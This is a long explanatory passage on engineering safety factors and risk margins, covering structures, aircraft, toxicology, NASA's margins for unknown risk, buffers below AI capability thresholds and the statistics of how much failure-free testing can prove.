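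A single number cannot reflect all of these differences well. In recent decades structural engineers have split it into partial safety factors, which increase each load and reduce the strength according to how uncertain each is. In the US building standards that Dr. Drang describes, engineers typically multiply the weight of the structure by 1.2 and the changeable load of people and furniture by 1.6. They multiply the calculated bending strength of steel by 0.90. Suppose the total load is 100. If 80 of it is the structure's own weight, the beam needs a calculated strength of (80 × 1.2 + 20 × 1.6) ÷ 0.90, or about 142. If 80 of it is people and furniture, the beam needs about 169.

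The steel code also uses different strength multipliers for different kinds of failure. Larsen and Raju list 0.90 for a bar that stretches permanently and 0.75 for one that breaks at a section weakened by holes.

*Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) explains that engineers often replace the average loads and strengths in these rules with characteristic values, such as a load that only 5% of cases exceed and a strength that only 5% of samples fall below. In the first case in the table, these values are about 133 and 167, which gives a safety factor of 1.26, compared with 2 for the averages. A stated safety factor therefore means little unless the engineer specifies which load and strength it compares.

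The partial factors in the US steel code were set by calibration. Researchers calculated the reliability index of existing designs that engineers considered safe and economical, then chose factors that would give similar reliability more consistently. They settled on an index of 3.0 for beams and columns and 4.5 for the connections between them. The research took seven years. Current US targets also depend on the consequences of a failure. They range from an annual failure probability of about 1 in 8,000, for structures that pose little danger to life and fail gradually, to 1 in 10 million for essential facilities.

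Aircraft have smaller safety factors than buildings. Civil Engineering Source, a publication of the American Society of Civil Engineers, gives 1.67 for steel that yields and 2.00 for steel that ruptures, whereas US rules for large aircraft generally require 1.5. One reason is that an aircraft has to lift any extra weight. Aircraft makers also know more about their loads and materials. They build many copies of a design, collect flight data, test materials extensively and control their suppliers closely. They can also load a prototype until it breaks, which hardly anyone does with a building. The factors are not strictly comparable, because the aircraft factor multiplies the largest load expected on any aircraft of that type in its lifetime, whereas some offices exceed the typical US design floor load of 50 pounds per square foot.

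Nobody derived the figure of 1.5 from a calculation of risk. Raju and colleagues trace it to the ratio between the breaking and yield strengths of a common aluminium alloy. Zipay and colleagues reject this explanation and list the alloy's ratio as 1.72. They say the US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in the 1930s because aircraft with roughly that factor were already flying safely.

Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4 makes an aircraft's structure about 4% lighter, which is a smaller saving than many engineers expect. NASA's usual factor for spacecraft is 1.4, and its engineers compensated for the lower factor with other controls, such as updating the flight software on launch day to limit the loads during ascent. For the Space Shuttle's lightweight fuel tank, they used factors between 1.25 and 1.29, but only where at least 75% of the load came from highly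 predictable sources such as steady thrust and weight.

### Tenfold factors for chemicals

Toxicologists cannot test a chemical on people until it harms them. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed instead taking a dose that caused no harm in animals and dividing it by 100. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* says regulators still use this number widely. They now explain it as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans, multiplied by another 10 for differences among humans.

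Later versions add more divisors. Clausen and Cantwell describe a divisor of up to 10 for using a short study to judge long exposure, another of 1 to 100 for gaps in the data, and a third for expert judgement. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the two basic divisors give a limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram for humans. If the toxicologist adds a divisor of 5 because the study lasted only 90 days, the limit falls to 0.1.

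Dividing the dose by 100 would divide the risk by 100 if risk rose in proportion to dose, but nobody knows the true relationship at very low doses. The factor for species assumes that people are at most about ten times as sensitive as the test animals, which can be badly wrong, as it was in the TGN1412 drug trial of 2006.

Clausen and Cantwell object that such rules can give a more precise answer than the data support. In their invented example, a study finds no blindness in rats at 4 milligrams per kilogram, so dividing by 10 for the difference between species gives a "safe" human dose of 0.4. A statistical analysis of the same information puts the highest harmless dose for humans anywhere between about 0.15 and 33, so a dose of 0.4 could be harmful. With less data the range widens, but the rule still gives 0.4. They accept that regulators often have to give an answer anyway, and conclude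 that any such answer is provisional.

### Whether calculated probabilities should replace factors

Critics of safety factors can point to the first two cases in the table, which have the same factor of 2 but risks that differ sixtyfold. The engineer D. Faulkner, whom Elishakoff quotes, called the safety factor a once useful invention that had become "a serious threat to real progress in design". Alfred Freudenthal, an early developer of structural reliability theory, thought it absurd to keep refining the analysis of stress and then divide the material's strength by a dubious number. Elishakoff adds that when engineers set factors separately for each way of failing, some parts end up needlessly heavy and others too weak. Designing every part to the same reliability would let them put the material where it is most useful.

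The probability of a rare failure is hard to estimate because it depends on the tails of the load and strength curves, where there are hardly any data. In *Model Sensitivity in Stress-Strength Reliability Computations*, a study for the US Army, Neal, Matthews and Vangel (1991) started with a design that should fail about once in a million uses. They then assumed that 1% of the loads and strengths came from populations with a much wider spread. The new curves were almost indistinguishable from the old ones on a graph, but the predicted failures rose from 1 to 1,011 per million.

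Ordinary statistical tests did not show which curve was right. The three researchers drew 100 strength values from a known distribution and compared them with six candidate curves. All six passed the test of fit, yet their predictions ranged from fewer than 1 failure per million to more than 4,000. They concluded that estimating such small failure probabilities accurately requires more than 1,000 samples and knowledge of the true distribution, which engineers never have. The choice of curve made little difference for a reliability of about 95%. A calculated failure probability of 1 in 20 therefore deserves much more trust than one of 1 in a million.

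Freudenthal shared some of these doubts. Neal and colleagues quote his view that, for complex structures, probabilities are useful for comparing designs but their absolute values "have no real significance" because nobody can check them by observation.

A statistician could reply that the calculation should include the chance that the theory is wrong. *Reliability based structural design* says that a Bayesian analysis, which can treat an engineer's doubts as probabilities, should in principle cover every uncertainty, although engineers in practice still add other protections. Suppose the engineer in the worked example thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in the way the third case describes. The overall probability of failure is then 0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.08, or about 0.008, which is about 40 times the original figure. Almost all of it comes from the 10%, which is a judgement,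 as the safety factor was. The calculation makes that judgement visible, so a reviewer can challenge it, but it leaves out any mistake that nobody thought to include.

Hansson would keep safety factors for this reason, as he would keep lifeboats on a supposedly unsinkable ship. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) see the two methods as complementary. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, while factors protect against dangers to which no meaningful probability can be assigned. This seems the better position, and much current practice already follows it. Calibrated codes use probabilities to choose the factors. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* sets minimum factors and allows lower ones only when an adequate engineering risk assessment justifies them.

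Neither method replaces checking the design and construction. Thorburn and MacArthur argued that too much attention to partial factors hides the real danger, a gross error in either one. If a builder leaves out half the bolts, raising the factor from 1.5 to 1.6 makes little difference to safety.

### How margins fail

Later changes can reduce a safety margin before it is needed. In Boston on 15 January 1919, a tank holding up to 2.3 million gallons of molasses burst and drowned 21 people. The owner had specified a safety factor of 3. Steel was in demand during the First World War, and the fabricator used thinner plate, which reduced the factor to about 1.8. The fabricator later argued that the plate was within tolerance. The owner dismissed complaints about leaks, had the tank painted brown to hide them, and never had an engineer or inspector assess the finished structure.

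A factor of 1.8 should still have been enough if the calculation had covered everything that mattered. Civil Engineering Source also cites metal fatigue from three years of filling and emptying as a cause, and suggests that warm molasses and a sudden freeze set off the collapse.

The Space Shuttle lost some of its safety margin in a way that was hard to see. After the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, engineers tested metal from a scrapped ring of the kind that attached the booster rockets to the fuel tank, and found it weaker than the design required. The accident investigation board told NASA to restore the safety factor of 1.4 and replace the deficient material. Raju and colleagues audited four NASA projects and recommended recalculating safety factors periodically as hardware ages, and not treating one waiver of a factor as a precedent for the next.

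Engineers can also use a large safety factor as an excuse to skip other work. Early in the shuttle programme, they agreed that modifications to certain Air Force payloads could fly without a new test if analysis showed a factor of 2. The payloads had already passed tests to their full design load. Zipay and colleagues found that engineers across the shuttle and space station programmes then came to use the same factor to justify structures that nobody had tested at all. They reject the practice because a factor of 2 does not protect against a brittle material or a misunderstanding of which parts carry the load.

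Extra strength does not prevent failures that do not depend on the quantity the engineers measured. Dr. Drang's examples are the Tacoma Narrows bridge, whose designers did not understand how wind would load it, and the Liberty ships of the Second World War, whose hulls cracked because engineers did not understand brittle fracture. Both had safety factors against the failures their designers knew about. Likewise, a server with twice the necessary capacity will still carry out a faulty instruction.

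Boeing's 737 fuselage test had the same weakness, because extra pressure cycles on a new section gave no margin against years of corrosion.

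## Adding a margin for failures missing from the analysis

A calculation of accident probabilities leaves out any failure that nobody listed, so its result needs a margin too. Suppose a space agency will accept a 1 in 150 chance of losing the crew on a flight, and a probabilistic risk assessment of a new vehicle gives 1 in 200. The vehicle meets the limit, but only if the analysts found every important danger. The true chance also includes dangers they missed or badly underrated, which NASA calls unknown and underappreciated risk. The agency can therefore require the calculated figure to be well below the limit, but it has to decide how far below.

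In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett looked to earlier projects for an answer. They were working for NASA, whose managers already held reserves of money, time and weight because early estimates were often too low. Apollo, the Space Shuttle and the Hubble and Webb telescopes each cost between 3 and 4.6 times the original estimate, after adjusting for inflation. NASA had no comparable rule for adding a margin to the estimated probability of losing a crew.

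### What the Shuttle assessments missed

Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle crew on one flight varied enormously:

| When analysts made the estimate | Chance per flight | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | Similar, with more use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house assessment, which covered only some systems |
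| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar, without combining the parts of the vehicle |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full assessments after the loss of *Columbia* |
| In hindsight, for the first flight in 1981 | 1 in 12 | The final risk model applied to the original design |

For the hindsight figure, NASA analysts used a model that included the lessons of both fatal accidents to calculate the risk at each launch. The redesign after the loss of *Challenger* in 1986 cut the risk by about 40%. Years later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's insulating foam, to comply with a directive from the US workplace safety regulator. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80%. Changes after the loss of *Columbia* reduced it by about 35%.

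Benjamin and his co-authors also needed to know what a good assessment would have shown at the time. To estimate this, one of them took the hindsight model and removed the lessons of the two accidents, by giving debris strikes and booster failures the lower probabilities that analysts assigned to them at the end of the programme. The total risk was about five times this estimate just before the 25th flight, *Challenger*'s last, and about three times the estimate before the 87th.

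Both accidents came from dangers that engineers knew about but had badly underestimated. The boosters' rubber seals could fail in the cold, and foam could damage the orbiter.

### Rockets and reactors

Rockets provide a larger sample. Of 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998, 15 had flown at least five times by the end of 1999. Across the first five launches of each of those 15 systems, 21 of 75 failed, or 28%. Of all 3,665 launches of the 19 systems, 251 failed, or about 7%. A system's first five launches were therefore about four times as likely to fail as the average launch.

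That comparison alone does not show how much an assessment would have missed, because most of these rockets never had one. For three of them, Benjamin and colleagues in effect extended the trend of slow improvement in later years back to the first launch, and counted any failures above that trend as missing risk. The initial risk was about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, and about 3 times for the American Atlas. The Delta rocket had almost no missing risk at first. Its engineers had started from the Thor rocket, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

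Total risk halved in about 40 flights for all three rockets and the Shuttle during the early period, when most of the risk came from dangers missing from the analysis. The fitted curve multiplies the risk by e^(−0.018) at each flight, so about a tenth remains after 125 flights. The rate was similar because every programme had the same policy of fixing each cause of failure once it had appeared. Much of the learning therefore required a failure, so this is a poor method when the first failure could kill a crew.

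Nuclear accidents give a similar figure, but from much less data. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 5,000 years, or four times the predicted rate. At the predicted rate, the chance of three or more accidents in that time was about 4%, so the prediction was probably too low, but three accidents are too few to show that it was low by a factor of 4. The study also covered only American reactors, and two of the accidents happened elsewhere.

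### The margin ratio

The margin ratio is the missing risk divided by the known risk. When the total is five times the known risk, the missing part is four times the known part and the ratio is 4. The total is then the known risk multiplied by one plus the ratio, which gives the rule for a new system:

limit for known risk = tolerable total risk ÷ (1 + margin ratio)

With a tolerable total of 1 in 150 and a ratio of 4, the calculated risk must be no more than 1 in 750. The vehicle that passed at 1 in 200 would now fail. The table applies the rule to the conditions that Benjamin and colleagues describe.

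| Margin ratio | Conditions | Limit for known risk if the total may be 1 in 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, and signs that the risk has levelled off | 1 in 150 |
| About 1 | Mild time pressure at most, safety ahead of cost and schedule, open management, no significantly new technology | 1 in 300 |
| About 2 | New technology and moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least equal to safety; or new technology and significant time pressure, with safety first and open management | 1 in 450 |
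| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, hierarchical management | 1 in 750 |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, very hierarchical management, technology well beyond existing knowledge | 1 in 1,500 |

"New technology" here includes combining existing parts in a new way, scaling a design beyond what its builders understand, and linking parts so tightly that a fault in one quickly affects others. Benjamin and colleagues particularly emphasize unrealistic schedules and budgets. They cite a standard method for estimating human error that multiplies the error rate by five when people continually lack time. Engineers in a hurry also have less time to look for the dangers the ratio is meant to cover.

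The margin is a multiple of the known risk rather than a fixed amount because many safety improvements also protect against dangers outside the analysis. After the *Columbia* accident, NASA began photographing the orbiter's surface in space to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. The argument for a multiple is weaker for a repair aimed at one narrow fault, which gives no such benefit.

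### How far to trust the ratios

The table distinguishes launch vehicles by time pressure, priorities, management and technology, but the ratios above zero are based mainly on four vehicles. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, especially when they occur together. For example, Soyuz and Atlas were both early Cold War rockets built in a hurry with new technology, whereas Delta had a proven predecessor. Part of the evidence for a ratio of 2 is hypothetical, because it assumes the early Shuttle had the improvements made after *Columbia*. The table also cites the Delta data in support of a ratio of 1, although they point to a ratio of about 0.

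Hindsight affects the Shuttle figure in two ways. First, someone who knew how both accidents had happened reconstructed the known risk, and a real team in 1985 might have made different mistakes. Second, the total includes only the dangers discovered by the end of the programme, so if others remained, the true factor was more than 5.

Engineers who modify a mature system have reason to restore some of the margin, even if the ratio had fallen to 0, because the system's long record is evidence about how it behaved before the change. NASA lost *Columbia* on the Shuttle's 113th flight, for example, and the foam had been changed after more than 80 flights.

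Benjamin and colleagues warn that the ratios do not apply if the known risk comes from a limited assessment, or from any method that deliberately leaves out potentially important dangers. The factor of 5 accounts for what a detailed assessment would have missed, and nobody had done one for the Shuttle in 1982. Multiplying that year's most pessimistic estimate, 1 in 1,000, by five gives 1 in 200, which is still far below the hindsight figure of 1 in 12.

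The method also gives managers a reason to describe their project too favourably. If they call it unhurried and open to dissent, the limit on known risk may be 1 in 300 instead of the stricter 1 in 750. Somebody outside the project should therefore choose which row of the table applies.

A fixed ratio can even penalise good analysis. Suppose a team calculates a known risk of 0.01 and, with a ratio of 4, a total risk of 0.05. It then discovers an accident scenario that adds another 0.01 to the known risk. With the same ratio, the total doubles to 0.10, although the team now knows more about its system.

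*A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) proposed a method that avoids this problem. Analysts begin with an estimate of the total probability of failure, based on similar systems, and subtract the part their analysis explains. If the total is 0.05, raising the known risk from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the unknown part from about 0.04 to about 0.03. The analysts then revise the total using the new result. They can also lower the unknown part after successful flights, which hardly change a conventional assessment.

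The weak point of this method is the initial estimate of how often the system will fail. For rockets, Everett and Dezfuli note that the best failure rates in history are around 1 in 200 launches, so a new design is unlikely to do better than about 1 in 500. Builders of a system with no close precedent have no such record to base an estimate on.

Despite these faults, using the ratios is better than the usual practice of comparing a calculated risk directly with an agency's limit. This is equivalent to using a ratio of 0, which the record supports only for systems with long service.

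### NASA's current guidance

NASA still uses this idea. The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) describes any estimate based only on identified scenarios as "systematically non-conservative". In its example, a complex mission with new technology has a calculated 0.01 chance of losing the crew. Because the missing risk may be as much as four times the known risk, the handbook raises the estimate to 0.05 before comparing it with the limit, which is equivalent to dividing the limit by five.

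The handbook tells engineers to derive a margin from past projects and expert judgement instead of giving a fixed table of ratios. They consider warning signs such as complexity, novelty, time pressure and poor management, and do this most thoroughly for the most important missions. An appendix repeats the total of 0.05 for a project that is rushed and technically new but puts safety first and has open management. The original table would give that project a ratio of about 2 and a total of 0.03, so the 0.05 is better read as an example of the arithmetic than as a recommended value.

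Dezfuli and colleagues also apply the method to cost and time. If a cost estimate based on a project's listed risks is $2 billion, but similarly complex and hurried projects have cost $3 billion, the method counts the $1 billion difference as missing risk. Cost is probably the easiest place for an organisation to start, because it can compare each finished project's actual cost with its first estimate.

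### Buffers below AI capability thresholds

AI developers test models only at intervals, so between two tests a model in training could cross a capability threshold that requires stronger safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic said it tested for dangerous abilities at regular intervals of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

A buffer sets the warning level below the threshold, so that the test gives an early warning. If a company tests whenever training compute has grown fourfold, it has to set the warning level low enough to catch any model that could reach the threshold with four times as much compute, and lower still if training continues during testing. Developers can also improve a finished model with better tools or instructions, which need little extra compute, so they need a maximum time between tests too.

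Such a buffer covers growth in ability between tests, but it does much less if the test overlooks an ability the model already has. The buffer also requires forecasting how ability will grow with compute in systems that nobody has built. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* admitted in 2023 that writing rules for such systems had an element of "building the airplane while flying it".

*Responsible Scaling*, from the US think tank IAPS, tentatively proposed that companies set the risk threshold for one level of safeguards a hundred times lower than the threshold for the next. If the higher threshold were a risk of 1 in 10,000 before safeguards, the lower one would be 1 in a million. But a company can use this approach only if it can estimate such small probabilities.

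The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of meeting part of the EU's AI Act, asks for a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the code set criteria for acceptable risk and apply them with a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for possible changes in the danger, such as improvements in the model after the assessment, as well as errors in the assessment and safeguards that people get around or switch off.

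The measure does not specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it. Another measure lets developers express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", to which a numerical margin cannot be applied. Two companies with the same test results could choose very different margins and both claim to comply.

The code lets reviewers challenge the choice. Before release, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risk, describes the margin, and sets out the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would fail. A reviewer could then ask what error the margin allows for. For example, if the developer assumes that its testers drew out nearly all of a model's ability, the reviewer could ask how much more than the tests showed the model could do before the decision would change.

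No leading developer appears to publish a numerical margin between its estimated risk and the risk it will tolerate. The AI evaluation group METR (2025) repeats the phrase "appropriate safety margins" in its template for company frameworks. The closest equivalent to a numerical margin may be the gap between the two multiples that Anthropic set before its 2025 trial of weapons planning, but Anthropic did not base that gap on any record of how often such trials had underestimated a model. Companies may have given the AI Office unpublished figures.

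### Deriving AI thresholds from expected harm

Most AI thresholds describe an ability in words, so there is no number to subtract a margin from. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the companies' cyber thresholds and found them only weakly linked to evidence. They want numerical thresholds, so that a developer can tell when it is getting close to one. They propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which analysts attach a probability to each link and update it as evidence arrives.

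*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks in a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success causes. If criminals make 1,000 attempts with a 2% chance of success and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $20 million. If an AI model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the chance to 3%, the expected harm rises by $25 million to $45 million. The paper adds up the increases for every kind of attack, then adjusts the total for how widely the developer releases the model.

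They applied this to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. They estimated that open public access to the model would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The $1 billion figure comes from California's definition of a catastrophic incident.

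Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, and they call the result an illustration. They start from a figure of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end, the added harm would still be about $14 billion, so their conclusion about public access still holds under their other assumptions. Whether restricted access would be safe enough depends heavily on guesses about how well safeguards work.

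Their proposed minimum trigger for cyber safeguards applies, regardless of the dollar figures, when a model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero with a fixed computing budget. They intended the statistical test to prevent one lucky success from activating the trigger, but a single success is enough to raise their chosen lower limit for the success rate above zero. The test might also miss an ability that a larger computing budget would reveal. On this simulation, raising the budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already passed the trigger when the proposal appeared in July, so it gave no advance warning for models of that generation.

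For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number. Most tests cover planning and written knowledge, and there is no agreed way to test how much AI helps with the later practical steps. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage also understates the risk if analysts miss a route through any stage. If an attacker has two independent ways to obtain a material, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of obtaining it is 19%, but an analysis that lists only one of them gives 10%.

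*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) would set the size of the safety buffer by multiplying a model's training compute by scores for autonomy and reach, each between 0 and 1. A powerful model in a sealed test environment would still get a small minimum score for reach, because developers can quickly connect it to other systems. The autonomy score is relative to the most autonomous system yet seen. If a new system has twice the autonomy of the previous leader, an older model's score halves even though it is as dangerous as before. This moving scale is a poor basis for a margin against absolute harm, although the paper presents it as an advantage.

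### Why the NASA ratios do not carry over to AI

Given the warning about limited assessments, a developer that works fast with new technology cannot simply multiply its own risk estimate by five. The estimate is sound only if it fully accounts for the known risk, but company frameworks concentrate on a few kinds of catastrophe, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that established methods of risk analysis had seen comparatively little use on advanced AI.

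AI also has no series of catastrophes and near-catastrophes, comparable to the launch record for rockets, from which to estimate the total risk. Thousands of rocket launches ended in a clear success or failure, and engineers could compare each new vehicle with its predecessors.

Much of the danger from AI also comes from people who intend harm. The NASA handbook treats deliberate attacks separately from accidents, because the likelihood of an attack can change quickly with circumstances. It advises analysts to assume that a credible attack will happen and to calculate the chance that the defences fail. A ratio derived from accidents caused by broken seals and falling foam does not help a developer estimate how many people will try to misuse a model, or how soon they will find a way past its safeguards.

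A developer also cannot assume that the risk missing from its analysis will halve after some number of uses. The rockets improved because engineers kept correcting the same design. AI companies replace their models within months, and each new model may bring dangers that its predecessor lacked. Some lessons still carry over, as they did from Thor to Delta, when a company keeps the same safeguards and corrects their faults.

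A developer could still start collecting the evidence that NASA had. For each model, the developer would record the ability its tests measured before release and the greatest ability anyone demonstrated afterwards. After enough models, the gaps between the two would show how large a margin the tests need. The EU code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties a margin should cover.

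In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed the simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. A later evaluation found six of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance, so such a record would need many more attempts for every model to be useful.

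## Working out how much a test can show

The rarer a failure has to be, the more attempts a test needs. If a test produces no failures, people can work out in their heads how much that proves, and it is usually less than they expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial fails with the same probability p and that no trial affects another. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so all of n trials pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, testers look for the p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

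(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

With few trials, the rule sets the limit slightly too high. If an AI model fails all ten attempts at a simulated network attack, the rule gives a limit of 30% on its success rate. The exact formula gives 26%, so the model might still succeed about one time in four.

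Here, "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. This is different from a 95% probability that the system is good enough, which also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test.

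*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars have no higher an injury rate.

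Aviation regulators want a critical system on an airliner to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given critical system in 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

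A developer that runs 10,000 test conversations with an AI model and sees no harmful reply can claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 3 in 10,000. If the public then has a billion conversations with the model, that rate allows up to 300,000 failures. The limit is higher if the test produces failures. With one failure, the limit is the rate at which the same test would produce one failure or none 5% of the time, which is about 4.7 in 10,000.

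| Failures in 10,000 conversations | Limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 in 10,000 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 in 10,000 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 in 10,000 | 1,050,000 |

### Software that must almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

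Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a month in service and testers can feed it ten a second, 16 days of testing covers more than a million years of service. But a flight-control computer handles about ten inputs a second in normal use, so testing it at that rate saves no time. Testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

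Removing bugs makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a real command and control system. After 40 failures, testing had taken 22 times as long as the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it had taken 70 times as long.

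The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long clean run to gain confidence in the repaired program.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But without independence, a system handling one input a second could have up to about a 1% chance of failing in any hour. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if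 their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are difficult for every programmer.

Testing cannot show that versions fail independently at these levels either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it.

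Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer with no earlier opinion, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. For an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the system must already have been observed for a billion hours without a failure.

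A company's record with earlier products is only limited evidence that its next one will be reliable enough. If its method has met the target in all ten of its past projects, a similar calculation gives an 11/12 chance that the next project will meet it too. Littlewood and Strigini accept that good engineers may build software that meets the airliner standard, but think nobody would know until it had been in service for a very long time. One solution they discuss is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be that reliable, an approach Britain's nuclear regulator takes with its cap on reliability claims.

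### Adding earlier evidence cautiously

A developer usually has some grounds for confidence before the first road test, such as simulations or checks on a car's emergency braking. Bayesian statistics can combine these with the test results, but the usual methods require the developer to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people have beliefs that detailed. If the developer instead picks a convenient curve for these probabilities, and the test then produces few failures or none, the choice of curve can largely determine the result.

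Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a belief the assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its design goal. It then finds the least favourable answer consistent with that belief.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the road-death example. Their imaginary company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor is 90% confident that it has succeeded. The claim to prove is only that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The worst case that fits this belief is a 90% chance that the cars only just meet the goal and a 10% chance that they are very slightly worse than human drivers.

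The odds in favour of the cars are therefore 9 to 1 before the test, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, because a worse car is more likely to cause one. After n such miles, the odds have grown by a factor of e^(dn), where d is the difference between the two death rates, about 1.08 per 100 million miles. Solving for n gives 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure.

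If the assessor starts only 10% confident, the odds have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The two methods give about the same answer when the starting confidence is 50%. The saving therefore depends on how well the assessor can justify the starting figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults.

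With only this starting belief, no amount of driving without a death can support a claim that the cars are safer than their design goal. A death also increases the mileage needed. After one death, supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles, three to four times as many as with two standard Bayesian starting assumptions.

Assessors who try to be cautious can also underestimate risk. The worst case for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, may not be the worst case for another, such as the expected failure rate. Incomplete data can cause a similar problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none.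 They found that if the log records failures but not their type, an assessor who tries to use it conservatively can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

Even counting the failures can be difficult. When the monitor brakes and the car doesn't crash, nobody can observe whether it would have crashed otherwise. Analysts have to work that out from the recorded data, usually with a simulation that may be wrong.

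### Why the result is usually too optimistic

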